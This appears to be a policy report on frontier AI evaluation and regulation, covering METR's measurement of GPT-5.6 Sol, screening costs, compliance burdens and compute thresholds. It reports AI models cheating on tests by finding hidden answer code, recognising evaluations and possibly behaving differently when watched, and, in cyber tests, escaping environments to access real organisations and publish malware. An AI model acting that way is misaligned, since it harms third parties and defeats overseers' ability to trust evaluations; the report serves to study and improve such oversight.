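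The comparison with a search engine matters legally under the FRONTIER Act, a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives. Its July text counts help with a weapon as a catastrophic risk only if the help isn't publicly available. Showing that a model answers questions about pathogens correctly therefore wouldn't be enough to show a catastrophic risk as the bill defines it.

Behaviour is harder to test than ability. A model only has to solve a problem once to show that it can, but it may behave well in 50 situations and badly in the next. In a September 2026 assessment of its own models, Anthropic described building tests that are representative of how a model behaves in use as an open research problem.

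### GPT-5.6 Sol: 11, 71 or 270 hours

METR, a US nonprofit, accepts no payment for evaluating frontier models, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. METR's June 2026 evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, then OpenAI's flagship model, shows that even a careful evaluator can sometimes conclude little from its own measurement.

METR measures a model's 50% time horizon. This is the length of task that the model completes half the time, with length measured by how long a skilled person would need. METR gives the model software tasks of many lengths and fits a curve to the results, which we can write as:

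P(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)^*β*)

Here *t* is the time a person needs for the task, *h* is the model's time horizon and *β* sets how quickly the model's chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, that chance is one half.

The estimate of *h* depends heavily on tasks near the limit of the model's ability. METR's suite had 228 tasks in January 2026, of which 31 take a person eight hours or more (METR, 2026). Only five take 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder. The tasks near a strong model's limit are these long ones, so a few results can change its estimate a lot.

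GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on some of the tasks. METR (2026) defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task disallows. In one case, the model found hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often than in any public model it had evaluated with the same set-up. The result then depended on how METR scored the cheating attempts:

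| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | None given; far beyond the range METR considers reliable |

All three estimates come from the same runs, yet the highest is about 24 times the lowest. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* notes that the lowest would put the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier Anthropic model, while the highest is nearly seven weeks of full-time human work.

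Each rule for scoring attempts that involve cheating has a flaw. Counting them as failures may understate the model's ability, because a model that took a shortcut might also have been able to solve the task honestly. Counting them as successes gives finding a bug in the test the same credit as days of engineering. Discarding them left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks. The upper end of that interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work.

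METR considered none of these numbers robust. It still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks and would not enable fully automated AI research. This conclusion was reasonable, but METR based it less on its own test than on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI supplied, and an extrapolation of the long-term trend in AI capabilities. METR also cautioned the public against treating the evaluation as formal oversight, partly because OpenAI had to approve the post.

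### Drawing out a model's full ability

A low score can mean that the model lacks an ability or that the evaluator failed to draw it out. Drawing out an ability, called elicitation, takes suitable tools, good prompts, enough attempts and often a version of the model with fewer safeguards. OpenAI gave METR a "railfree" version of GPT-5.6 Sol, access to its raw chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes before it answers) and a guide to setting up OpenAI's own coding software. An evaluator without these might have underestimated the model's abilities.

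METR believes that prompts and task instructions can change how often a model cheats, so two evaluators could get different results from the same model without either making a mistake.

A failed attempt is much weaker evidence about a model's abilities than a successful one. Suppose a model can complete a dangerous task in 2% of attempts. An evaluator who tries 50 times has a 36% chance of seeing no success (0.98^50), while an attacker who tries 200 times has a 98% chance of at least one success. If the evaluator saw none, a report that the model "failed the task" would be accurate but badly misleading. Evaluators should therefore report how many attempts they made and how hard they tried, so that readers can judge whether the model lacks the ability or the test was too weak to reveal it.

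### Models that recognise a test

Elicitation becomes harder still when a model can tell that it is being tested. It might behave better than in ordinary use, or deliberately perform worse. Evaluators can look for signs of this in the model's chain of thought, but a model doesn't always write down what affects its answer. According to Anthropic, as quoted in thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6*, that model mentioned being in a test less often than its predecessor did, but further analysis suggested that it could often distinguish tests from real use without mentioning it.

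Tests of a model's behaviour can miss problems. In a March 2026 review of Anthropic's sabotage risk report on Opus 4.6, METR (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the model's own misaligned actions was very low but not negligible. But it doubted that Anthropic's alignment assessment was sensitive enough, because the model's awareness of being tested might have weakened the results. METR also knew of some minor misbehaviour that the assessment had missed, and suspected there was more.

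Some evaluators now measure whether models can tell that they are being tested. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, placed four models in simulated work at an AI laboratory to see whether they would sabotage safety research, and also examined whether the models could distinguish evaluation from deployment. Measuring this awareness helps readers judge how much weight to give a clean result, but it can't show how a model would have behaved if it had taken the test for real work.

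In its report on GPT-5.6 Sol, METR found it reassuring that the model misbehaved openly, since this suggested that OpenAI would also notice worse behaviour. METR might become more worried if future models misbehaved much less, because they could have learned to avoid detection. A spotless result would then be consistent with either a safe model or one that is very good at deception. METR says that evaluators can't determine which it is with traditional pre-release tests and need deep access to the developer's internal systems.

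Since then, METR has moved towards that kind of evidence. Its 2026 recommendations cover how to analyse a developer's internal incidents and whether AI agents inside the company could do serious harm without anyone catching them. The depth of the work still varies widely. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, relied solely on the company's internal report and described their METR review as relatively lightweight. The same month, Anthropic announced employee-level access for six METR researchers and listed what it expects of an outside evaluator. One requirement, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), is being able to notice when an evaluation has failed, for instance because a model is pretending to be aligned.

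Outsiders can't easily check internal evidence. METR used confidential data and staff interviews for a November 2026 report on how fast Anthropic is developing its systems. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the company's heavy redactions make METR's work harder to verify, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

### A quick screen before the full test

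Thorough elicitation takes experts and time, so Anthropic's 2024 post reserved it for models that a quick automated screen had flagged. Developers would run the screen on their own systems. It would test broadly and err towards false alarms, because missing a danger is worse than running an unnecessary second test.

An example with invented numbers shows the appeal of the screen. Suppose five of 100 models are dangerous. The screen flags 98% of the dangerous models and clears 80% of the safe ones. It costs 1 unit per model, and the full test costs 50.

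- Dangerous models flagged: 5 × 0.98 = 4.9
- Safe models flagged: 95 × 0.20 = 19
- Models sent to the full test: 23.9, or about 24
- Total cost: (100 × 1) + (23.9 × 50) = 1,295

Fully testing all 100 models would cost 5,000, so the screen saves about three-quarters of the money and misses an average of 0.1 dangerous models.

So far, this assumes that the full test never misses a dangerous model. If it catches only a fraction *s* of the dangerous models it examines, the two stages together catch 0.98 × *s*:

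| Dangerous models the full test catches | Caught by both stages, out of 5 | Missed |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 4.9 | 0.1 |
| 90% | 4.4 | 0.6 |
| 70% | 3.4 | 1.6 |
| 50% | 2.5 | 2.5 |

Making the screen perfect would catch at most another tenth of a model, while raising the full test from 70% to 90% would catch about one more. A regulator with money to spare should therefore spend it on the full test. The screen saves enough to allow this: even if a better full test cost 100 units instead of 50, the total would be 2,490, about half the cost of giving every model the 50-unit test.

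The calculation also assumes that passing one stage doesn't make a dangerous model more likely to pass the other. A model that recognises tests might behave well in both. If one of the five dangerous models did this, the regime would catch only about 3.5 of the five, even with a full test that catches 90% of the others it examines (4 × 0.98 × 0.9), and more tests of the same kind wouldn't catch the model that recognises them.

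Another difficulty is that the developer runs the screen, so no outsider examines a model that the developer wrongly clears, whether by mistake or on purpose. Because the screen is cheap to run, an evaluator could address this by rerunning it on a random sample of the models that developers had cleared.

Real regulators also wouldn't know the 98%. To estimate it, they would need models they already knew were dangerous. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes something close to such a model, which researchers deliberately trained on 80 flawed environments that rewarded cheating. In simulations, this model tended to break out of its test environment and attack other simulated systems. Anthropic's public models didn't misbehave to the same degree in the same simulations. Tests that can tell these models apart deserve more confidence than tests nobody has tried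 on a bad model, though a fault that researchers plant may be easier to find than one that develops unnoticed.

### What counts as passing

Even when evaluators have a good measurement, someone has to decide which results are acceptable. Current proposals differ more on this than on how to test.

The July text of the FRONTIER Act bill would weigh a model's benefits against its catastrophic risk. Suppose a model would bring benefits worth $20 billion and could cause a disaster costing $1 trillion. The break-even probability of disaster is:

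$20 billion / $1 trillion = 2%

If an evaluator can say only that the probability lies between 0.1% and 5%, the expected loss lies between $1 billion and $50 billion, and a model with $20 billion in benefits could pass or fail. A capability test doesn't supply this probability, because the probability also depends on how many people would try to misuse the model and whether the safeguards would stop them. Under this standard, if the benefits doubled to $40 billion, the law would tolerate twice the chance of disaster, even if the people at risk received none of the benefits.

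The bill's standard rightly counts both safeguards and benefits. But it requires evaluators to forecast a model's gains and losses across the whole economy, and no test can provide that forecast.

A developer's own framework is much easier to apply. OpenAI's sets capability levels for several kinds of risk and attaches safeguards to those levels. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) treats the models as "High" in cybersecurity and in biological and chemical risk, but below High in AI self-improvement. OpenAI released them with added safeguards. An auditor can check whether the company followed its framework, as the bill's annual audit would require.

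The weakness is that developers write their own rules. Under the bill, the government would limit this by setting minimum requirements for frameworks, and large developers would have to publish a justification within 30 days of a significant change. Still, each developer would identify its own risk thresholds, so two companies could release equally dangerous models under different rules.

A fixed capability limit would treat every developer alike, but whether a model passes can depend on how the test is scored. Under a law that barred the release of any model with a time horizon above 40 hours, GPT-5.6 Sol would pass if METR counted cheating attempts as failures, and fail if METR discarded them or counted them as successes. The company would therefore dispute the definition of cheating. Even with the standard method, the confidence interval reaches 40 hours. A fixed limit also does not account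 for safeguards, and a capable model with strong safeguards may be safer than a weaker one without them.

METR treated uncertainty more cautiously in its 2025 evaluation of another OpenAI model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. It estimated an upper bound on the capabilities OpenAI might reach over the next six months, then asked whether those capabilities could be enough to cause particular kinds of harm. Under this approach, an imprecise measurement raises the upper bound and makes a model harder to clear. If the limit applied to the best estimate instead, a developer could benefit from a test too imprecise to show a problem.

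A capability limit seems most useful as a trigger for closer examination. If the upper bound on a model's capability exceeds the limit, evaluators could judge whether the safeguards are adequate for a model that might be that capable. The decision would still require judgement, but about things evaluators can investigate.

### Tests that reached real organisations

Good elicitation can be dangerous. To find out what a model can do in a cyberattack, evaluators switch off some of its safeguards and tell it to attack a target. In 2026, several of these tests had effects outside the test environment.

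In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped an isolated test environment and breached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs and found that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three real organisations (*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026). The runs behind these incidents took place in or through test environments at Irregular, an outside evaluation company. The instructions said the models had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular had left the connection open.

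In the case with the most serious impact, a model reached a database containing several hundred rows of an organisation's live data. In another, a model published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems. Neither of the first two organisations Anthropic managed to contact had noticed anything.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, had a similar problem that month. AISI's *Incident Report* says the institute tests models under deliberately permissive conditions, with internet access and with some safety filters turned off. In 10 of 122 runs, agents acted against real people or organisations without permission. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing*. The attempts failed and caused no known harm,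 according to AISI's technical report, quoted in Willison (2026). The law firm Pinsent Masons notes that AISI had not explicitly told the agents what they must not do online. AISI ended the tests once it detected the activity.

These incidents also exposed gaps in earlier testing. In July, Anthropic first described its cases as closer to operational failures, because the models had written that the systems they attacked were simulated. After more analysis, it concluded in September that the models had been reckless and had dismissed evidence that the systems were real. It admitted that it had relied too much on what Claude said it believed. Its first search had also missed a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic acknowledged that its pre-release checks had given no warning of misalignment this severe, and has since added tests for these behaviours.

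If a model mistakes a test for real work, its behavior may show how it would act in use. Evaluators had focused mostly on that mistake, but a model that mistakes real work for a test may do damage.

Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on 23 July, the day its review began and found signs of internet access. It kept external cyber evaluations of unreleased models on hold while it tightened the rules, and had resumed them by 31 August. Outside evaluators who test such models with reduced cyber safeguards must now commit to:

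- isolating the test environment from the internet by default, and checking this before every evaluation
- confirming that the model can complete the task without leaving the permitted area
- stating in the instructions which systems and actions are off limits
- monitoring each run live, and ending it if the model goes out of bounds

METR also checked its own evaluations. In an August 2026 security update, it reported that an initial scan had found no evidence of agents hacking third parties (METR, 2026).

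The new rules are sensible, but isolating a model from the internet makes some tests less realistic. A real attacker has internet access, and a model tested without it may look less capable than it is. Anthropic still allows for tests that need a connection, and says it will work with evaluators to check whether they can reliably stop a run that goes wrong.

The pause also showed how much outside testing depends on the developer. Stopping was the right decision in July, but a company could use the same power to protect its commercial interests by halting an evaluation that was going badly. A law that requires testing would need to let someone other than the developer decide when a safety pause begins and how long it lasts.

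## What testing costs and why small developers feel it more

Evaluators and frontier developers rarely publish what a test costs. METR charges developers nothing, so its donors pay for the work, and most other contracts are private. Anyone who wants a total has to add up evaluator fees, computing power, staff time, secure access, delay and legal exposure.

### Six kinds of cost

Fees mostly pay for experts' time, so they depend on how much the evaluator examines. After OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face in July 2026, the only outside investigation was by three researchers who spent six days at OpenAI's offices, according to *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026). At an illustrative $2,000 per researcher per day, their time would cost $36,000. They were limited to seven agreed questions and could not query the main model involved. At the same rate,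 ten experts auditing a whole company for 60 working days would cost $1.2 million.

Computing costs rise with how thorough the test is. If a model completes a dangerous task in 2% of attempts, the number an evaluator needs for a 95% chance of seeing it succeed is:

*n* = ln(0.05) / ln(0.98) ≈ 149

At an illustrative $20 per attempt, testing 100 such tasks would cost about $300,000. If the model succeeded only 0.2% of the time, the evaluator would need about 1,500 attempts per task, and the cost would rise to $3 million. The number of attempts needed does not depend on the size of the developer.

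Ordinary benchmarks cost much less than searches for rare dangers, which need repeated attempts by experts. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor and colleagues (2025) ran AI agents 21,730 times on standard tests of useful skills, across nine models and nine benchmarks. The runs cost about $40,000 in total, or less than $2 each.

Staff time is easy to overlook. Engineers have to set up the model for the evaluator, find records and answer questions. *Sarbanes-Oxley Act* (2025), a US Government Accountability Office study of financial audits, notes that companies may not fully count the hours they spend on those audits. In a laboratory of 30 people, the engineer who answers the evaluator's questions may also have to train the next model.

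Secure access requires isolated computers, supervised reading rooms and legal agreements. Under Anthropic's 2026 framework, evaluators who use models with weakened safeguards would also need security that matches the damage a leak could do. They would presumably pass the cost on to whoever pays them.

More testing can sometimes replace access to a model's internals. Goyal and colleagues simulated three kinds of audit, varying the auditor's level of access, the number of queries and the size of the neural network the auditor trained to analyse the answers. More queries and a larger network helped more than access when the auditor was estimating how differently a model treated two groups. Access was decisive for catching a developer that reported a false response. The first increase in access to the model's internals helped most when the auditor was looking for lies by a language model.

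A developer could therefore offer a fairness auditor more queries in place of some access, but the same trade would weaken a check on the developer's honesty. It is unclear how much money this would save, because the study gave no prices and the first two audits used small classifiers, which are far simpler than a frontier model.

Delay could cost a young company more than the test itself. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in November 2026 that developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a more capable model to improve later ones, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). Anthropic plans to try a 14-day wait. Such a wait would slow research without necessarily stopping sales, but a release review could stop both. A company with $60 million in the bank, spending of $5 million a month and no other product to sell would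 use up a quarter of its cash during a 90-day delay, while a large developer would go on selling its older models.

Legal costs include penalties and the lawyers who help a company avoid them. California's SB 53 caps penalties at $1 million per violation, while New York's RAISE Act allows $3 million for repeat violations, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026). Reporting deadlines add staffing costs. California gives developers 15 days to report a safety incident, but New York gives them 72 hours, so they need someone on call on weekends.

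### Published estimates

Rinehart (2025), in *Why New York’s New AI Legislation Is Problematic*, asked leading chatbots to read the RAISE Act and estimate how many hours a frontier developer would need to comply. Their estimates ranged from 1,070 to 2,810 hours for the first year and from 280 to 1,600 for each later year. At an illustrative $150 an hour, the first year would cost about $160,000 to $420,000, excluding auditors' fees, computing power and delay. The estimates predate New York's amendments to the law.

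The method is also shaky. Rinehart had earlier used chatbots to estimate the cost of other rules and compared their answers with official figures. The chatbots' estimates were consistently much higher in a forum post, *How much might AI legislation cost in the U.S.?*, but his article on the RAISE Act describes them as often similar at first, with higher costs in later years. In either account, he compared the chatbots' forecasts with official forecasts, not with what companies had spent.

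The best-known cost estimates for the EU AI Act come from the European Commission's 2021 impact assessment, which put compliance at €6,000 to €7,000 for a high-risk AI system worth €170,000. Verification would add €3,000 to €7,500, bringing the total to about 5% to 9% of the system's price. A supporting study by Renda and colleagues (2021) estimated that a company without a quality management system would pay €193,000 to €330,000 to set one up and about €71,400 a year to maintain it.

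Those figures are for products such as hiring software. The Commission published them before legislators added duties for general-purpose models, so they don't include the cost of evaluating a frontier model.

AEI reports that California's fiscal analysis of AB 1018, a bill on automated decisions, found that state agencies might together pay hundreds of millions of dollars a year to comply. Because that figure covers government compliance, it is little help in estimating what a developer would pay to have a model tested.

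### Fixed costs as a share of revenue

A cost is regressive if it takes a larger share of a small company's revenue than of a large one's. If a duty costs every company the same amount *F*, its share of revenue *R* is *F* / *R*. For an illustrative duty of $2 million:

| Annual revenue | Cost | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|
| $20 million | $2 million | 10% |
| $500 million | $2 million | 0.4% |
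| $50 billion | $2 million | 0.004% |

The smallest company's burden is 2,500 times the largest's. Large developers release more models, which narrows the gap a little. If the largest company paid for ten such tests a year and the smallest for one, their shares would be 0.04% and 10%.

Measuring the cost of testing against revenue can exaggerate the burden on a company that has raised a lot of money but sells little. A laboratory with $20 million in sales and a $400 million research budget would spend 0.5% of that budget on the $2 million testing requirement. It could afford the test much more easily than an ordinary company with the same sales.

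### Sarbanes-Oxley and the companies just below the line

US financial auditing has two decades of data on this problem. Section 404(b) of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act requires an outside auditor to check the internal controls that keep a public company's accounts reliable. Companies with less than $75 million in public float, roughly the market value of shares held by outsiders, have never had to comply.

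In early figures, public companies worth $75 million or less paid a median of $1.14 in audit fees per $100 of revenue, compared with 13 cents for those worth over $1 billion, according to Fox News' *Sarbanes-Oxley Takes Toll on Smaller Firms*, which cites a 2006 GAO report. A table of GAO's figures in RAND's *Do Benefits of Sarbanes-Oxley Justify the Costs?* shows the share falling with each larger size group. However, these fees cover the whole audit, and the check on controls is only part of it.

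GAO's 2025 study of 98 companies that lost their exemption comes closer to isolating the cost of that check. Their audit fees rose by a median of $219,000, or 13%, in the year they lost it. The sample doesn't represent all public companies, and the figure leaves out internal costs.

Politicians often quote higher figures. Ho reports in *House panel revisits Sarbanes-Oxley as smaller companies cite rising burdens* that Representative Ann Wagner, who had asked GAO for the study, said the requirement can cost small companies over $1 million a year. One biotechnology company told GAO it expected to pay an extra $900,000, including internal work. So Wagner's figure is possible but probably far from typical.

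Internal compliance costs also take a larger share of revenue at smaller companies. In a 2023 survey that GAO cites, these costs averaged $1 million to $1.3 million for companies with revenue of $1 billion to $10 billion, and about $1.8 million for those with revenue above $10 billion.

Dharmapala (2016), in *Estimating the Compliance Costs of Securities Regulation*, tested whether companies stayed small to avoid the rule, using about 161,000 annual company filings from 1993 to 2015. He fitted a smooth curve to the number of companies at each size, leaving out those near $75 million, and compared the curve with the actual number there. The two matched before the act, but afterwards there were 257 more filings than the expected 1,334 in the range from $66 million to $75 million, an excess of 19%. From this he estimated that avoiding the rule was worth $4 million to $6 million to a company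 near the limit, over all the years it expected to stay below it.

Researchers disagree about how the companies stayed under the limit. Gao, Wu and Zimmerman (2009), whose study Dharmapala summarises, found that companies under the limit invested less and paid out more to shareholders. Ewens, Xiao and Xu (2022), in *Regulatory Costs of Being Public*, found that companies mostly replaced shares with debt and did not change their operations. If Ewens and colleagues are right, many of these companies looked small on one measure without shrinking their business.

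Ewens and colleagues estimated that disclosure and governance rules together cost the median public company 4.1% of its market value, but removing all the costs they measured would have reversed only 7.4% of the decline in companies' likelihood of going public. Ewens told Columbia Business School that he doubts companies will manipulate their size forever, because they want to grow.

For AI, this suggests that a modest testing fee wouldn't persuade many companies to stop growing. A company about to pass $500 million in revenue has little reason to turn customers away to avoid a $2 million testing cost. It would have a much stronger reason if the rule could delay its main product by three months.

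The burden can also grow without any change in the law. A member of one company's audit committee told GAO that auditors spent 3,000 hours testing its controls in 2012 and 8,000 in 2024, while fees rose from about $900,000 to $3 million. The regulator said its standards had not changed since 2007. AI evaluators will have at least as much reason to add tests, since models keep acquiring new abilities.

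### Small firms after the GDPR

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018, shows that a law covering companies of nearly every size can hurt small ones more. *Privacy Regulation and Firm Performance* (Chen, Frey and Presidente, 2022) compared companies in 61 countries by how exposed their industries were to the EU market. Exposed companies' profits fell by about 8% on average. The fall was almost twice as large for small technology companies, while the law had little effect on the profits of large ones.

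*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janssen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) followed 4.1 million apps on Google's app store from 2016 to 2019. It attributed the exit of about a third of available apps to GDPR and found that the number of new apps fell by half. The study counts apps, so it doesn't directly compare small companies with large ones.

Customers' choices can add to small developers' disadvantage. *Privacy and Market Concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2023) tracked the outside technology suppliers used by more than 27,000 websites. A week after the GDPR took effect, websites used 15% fewer suppliers for EU visitors. They were more likely to keep the biggest suppliers, which raised market concentration by 17%. A hospital might similarly prefer a large developer with an audit report to a small one that is legally exempt from audits.

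The GDPR also restricted how companies could use data, and using data was the main source of income for many small companies. A testing rule wouldn't do that, so these numbers probably overstate its effect on small developers. The Sarbanes-Oxley evidence better reflects the cost of an audit.

### Relief and its drawbacks

Exemption is the simplest relief because exempt companies pay nothing to comply. But nobody checks them, and they aren't always low-risk. In GAO's sample of 100 corrections to published accounts, 73% of the exempt companies reported both ineffective controls and material weaknesses, compared with 59% of the others. Official data for 2014 to 2016 were more mixed. Ordinary exempt companies restated their accounts about as often as mid-sized non-exempt ones, but young "emerging growth" companies did so more often.

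Claims Journal (2011) reports that when Congress considered exempting companies with a public float of up to $250 million from an extra check, staff at the US securities regulator found no specific evidence that the savings would justify the lost protection. Investors can at least demand a lower price for shares in a company without the check, but people harmed by an untested AI model may never have dealt with its developer.

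Tiered duties make the jump from exempt to covered less abrupt, because a growing company takes on the costs in stages. California gives "frontier developers" fewer duties than "large frontier developers", according to Future of Privacy Forum's *TFAIA RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2025). But each tier also adds a threshold that lawyers can argue over, and a company may restructure to stay below the next one.

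Scaled fees would share the bill according to size. Suppose the three companies in the table each need a $2 million test and pay for all three through a levy on revenue. The levy would be about 0.012%:

- the company with $20 million in revenue would pay about $2,400
- the company with $500 million would pay about $59,000
- the company with $50 billion would pay about $5.9 million

This removes almost all of the small company's fee but does not reduce its staff time or delay. The largest developer would also finance 99% of the fund, so the fund's managers would need protection from that developer's influence. Anthropic's 2026 framework proposes pooled funding mainly to keep evaluators independent, and reducing the burden on small developers would be a useful side effect.

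Publicly funded testing, which Anthropic's 2024 post called for, goes further by charging developers nothing. In the US, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation has a budget of $15 million, which Third Way, in *Check Before Launch*, considers too little to assess models reliably. At $2 million each, the whole budget would pay for seven full evaluations. Taxpayers would also subsidise companies that can easily afford their own tests, unless the government charged those companies.

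Shared test suites save developers from each writing the same tests. Checking a suite for mistakes need not cost much. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) puts the cost of using an AI model to check a 500-task benchmark for faulty tasks at $200 to $400. That excludes the cost of running the tests on a new model and of paying experts to try to draw out its full ability. A quick automated screen before the full test can reduce costs further. However, developers can train on a public test, deliberately or by accident, and tests for weapons knowledge can't safely be public at all.

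Longer deadlines let small companies learn from others and wait for evaluators to become more efficient. Experience with Sarbanes-Oxley partly supports this. Costs fell for companies of all sizes after 2004, and a 2007 revision of the auditing standard removed unnecessary procedures. But regulators kept postponing the audit requirement for small companies until Congress exempted them permanently in 2010. An AI model might be taken off the market before a two-year extension ends.

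### The EU's package for small companies

The EU AI Act combines several of these measures for small and medium-sized enterprises. These companies have fewer than 250 employees and meet limits on turnover or assets. artificialintelligenceact.eu, a guide by the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, lists the main provisions:

- free, priority access to regulatory sandboxes, where companies try out products under a regulator's supervision
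- assessment fees in proportion to the company's size
- simpler forms for technical documents, along with training and advice
- a lower ceiling on fines
- help with taking part in setting standards

For most companies, the maximum fine is the higher of a fixed sum and a percentage of worldwide turnover, but for small companies it is the lower of the two. Where the law sets €15 million or 3%, a small company with €10 million in turnover faces a maximum of €300,000 instead of €15 million.

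The evidence for sandboxes is weaker than it looks. The guide notes that companies that completed testing in a British financial sandbox received 6.6 times as much investment. But those companies had won a place in the sandbox and then passed its tests, so investors might have favoured them anyway. A European sandbox also doesn't protect a company from claims by people harmed in its experiments.

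Most of this help is for companies selling products such as medical or hiring software. Developers of general-purpose models get a looser promise that their duties will be proportionate to the kind of company they are. The definition of a small company also fits them poorly, because a laboratory with 100 employees, €1 billion from investors and no sales could fall below the turnover limit while training a very capable model.

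### Firms that build on a tested model

Most small AI companies rent access to a frontier model or download an open-weight model and build a product around it, rather than training a frontier model themselves. If a developer with $50 billion in revenue spends $20 million on tests and spreads the cost evenly over its prices, those prices rise by 0.04%. A small company that pays $100,000 a year for access would pay $40 more.

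Other effects of testing could do more harm to a small company that builds on another developer's model. A review might delay a model the company's product needs, or the developer might add safeguards that block legitimate requests. A company selling tools to biologists would notice the blocked requests sooner than one writing advertisements. If the developer replaces or restricts the model after an audit, its customers have to test their own products again.

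Small developers that build on a tested model still have duties of their own. In the EU, those duties depend on what the product is for, whether or not the underlying model counts as posing systemic risk. A hiring tool, for example, still needs its own assessment. The original RAISE bill went further and extended its rules to models built on top of covered ones, according to Rinehart.

Companies that rely on open-weight models also risk having fewer to choose from. Anthropic's 2024 post argued that anyone releasing the weights of a model capable of serious misuse would have to make it resist later retraining, and conceded that such precautions were inherently very costly. A developer that planned to give its model away may decide not to release it, and small companies would then lose a cheap alternative to renting one.

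### The regulatory capture dispute

Anthropic raised the danger of regulatory capture before most of its critics did. In a 2024 post, it accepted that a well-funded AI company could capture any form of policy. It warned that even accurate safety tests would favour companies with greater resources if they were hard to administer. It also suspected that industry-led groups would tend to prefer rules with high compliance costs for everyone.

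Critics say this describes Anthropic's own plan. After the company called for mandatory testing, Beeble argued in a blog post that independent tests would be a "massive barrier" for a startup in a garage. *Against AI Regulatory Capture*, a September 2026 opinion column in Townhall, describes audits as "fixed costs a large company absorbs easily and a startup cannot". It quotes David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, who predicted that a push by the companies for their own regulatory framework would be "just another bid for regulatory capture".

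Critics are right that a fixed cost weighs more heavily on a small company, but small startups wouldn't have to take the tests. Anthropic's framework covers only developers that train with more than 10²⁵ FLOP and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. For developers that large, a duty costing $2 million is at most 0.4% of revenue or 0.2% of research spending. About five to eight companies fall under California's SB 53, according to Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law?*, and New York has since moved to a revenue-based definition of large developers too. Townhall warns that Anthropic would clear a size threshold and startups would not, but under Anthropic's proposal the duties apply only to developers above the threshold.

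Exempt developers could still face testing costs if a government later lowers the limits or customers come to expect an audit. According to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, the US state measures that became law mirror existing industry practice, while stricter ones failed. Large developers have therefore already paid for most of what such laws require, but a newcomer that grows past the limit has to build it all from scratch.

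Townhall would rather rely on legal liability, which grows with the harm a product does, and complains that Amodei's September essay doesn't mention it. Anthropic had already said in its June framework that complying with the new rules shouldn't protect a developer from lawsuits, and InfoCom reports that Amodei's November proposal would also keep existing liability. Liability would be much fairer to a small company whose product harms nobody. But a company with $20 million can't pay for a billion-dollar disaster, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it too little reason to prevent one.

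Safety advocates accuse Anthropic of nearly the opposite fault. In October 2026 they complained that its leaked draft of a federal bill would make a dangerous model harder to stop, and the company promised changes (Stanciuc 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). The draft would also have displaced some state laws. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied that the company would clarify the states' continuing role, including in setting standards for evaluators. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, a post by thezvi, includes his statement and denies that the draft offered the very strong federal standard Anthropic had said should come first.

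A large developer can gain from a law that exempts every startup. If a weak federal test replaced stricter state rules, the few companies it covered would save money, and the public would bear the extra risk.

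## Using training compute to decide which models are tested

For most small companies, a good coverage rule matters more than any discount on fees. The rule determines which models are tested, so it has to rely on something regulators can measure beforehand. Since 2023, policymakers in Washington, Brussels and Sacramento have used training compute for this purpose.

### From parameters to FLOP

The usual estimate, six operations per parameter per token, follows from how a language model learns. For each token, the model first makes a prediction, which takes about two operations per parameter (one multiplication and one addition). The training software then works backwards through the model to find how each parameter should change, which takes about four more. For a model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of text:

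6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP

A law with a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP would cover this model, while one with a threshold of 10²⁶ would exempt it.

Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 405B is a real model of about this size. *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study by Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) for the European Commission's research service, estimates its training compute at 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP using the simple formula. A detailed calculation that includes the extra work of processing long texts gives 4.06 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a difference of about 6%.

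A second method starts from the hardware:

training compute = number of chips × peak speed × training time × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of peak speed that the chips reach, typically 20% to 60%. Meta used 16,384 Nvidia H100 chips, each with a peak speed of nearly 10¹⁵ operations a second. At an assumed utilisation of 40%, they would take about 67 days to perform 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations. An outsider who knew only the number of chips and the training time could misestimate the training compute by a factor of up to three.

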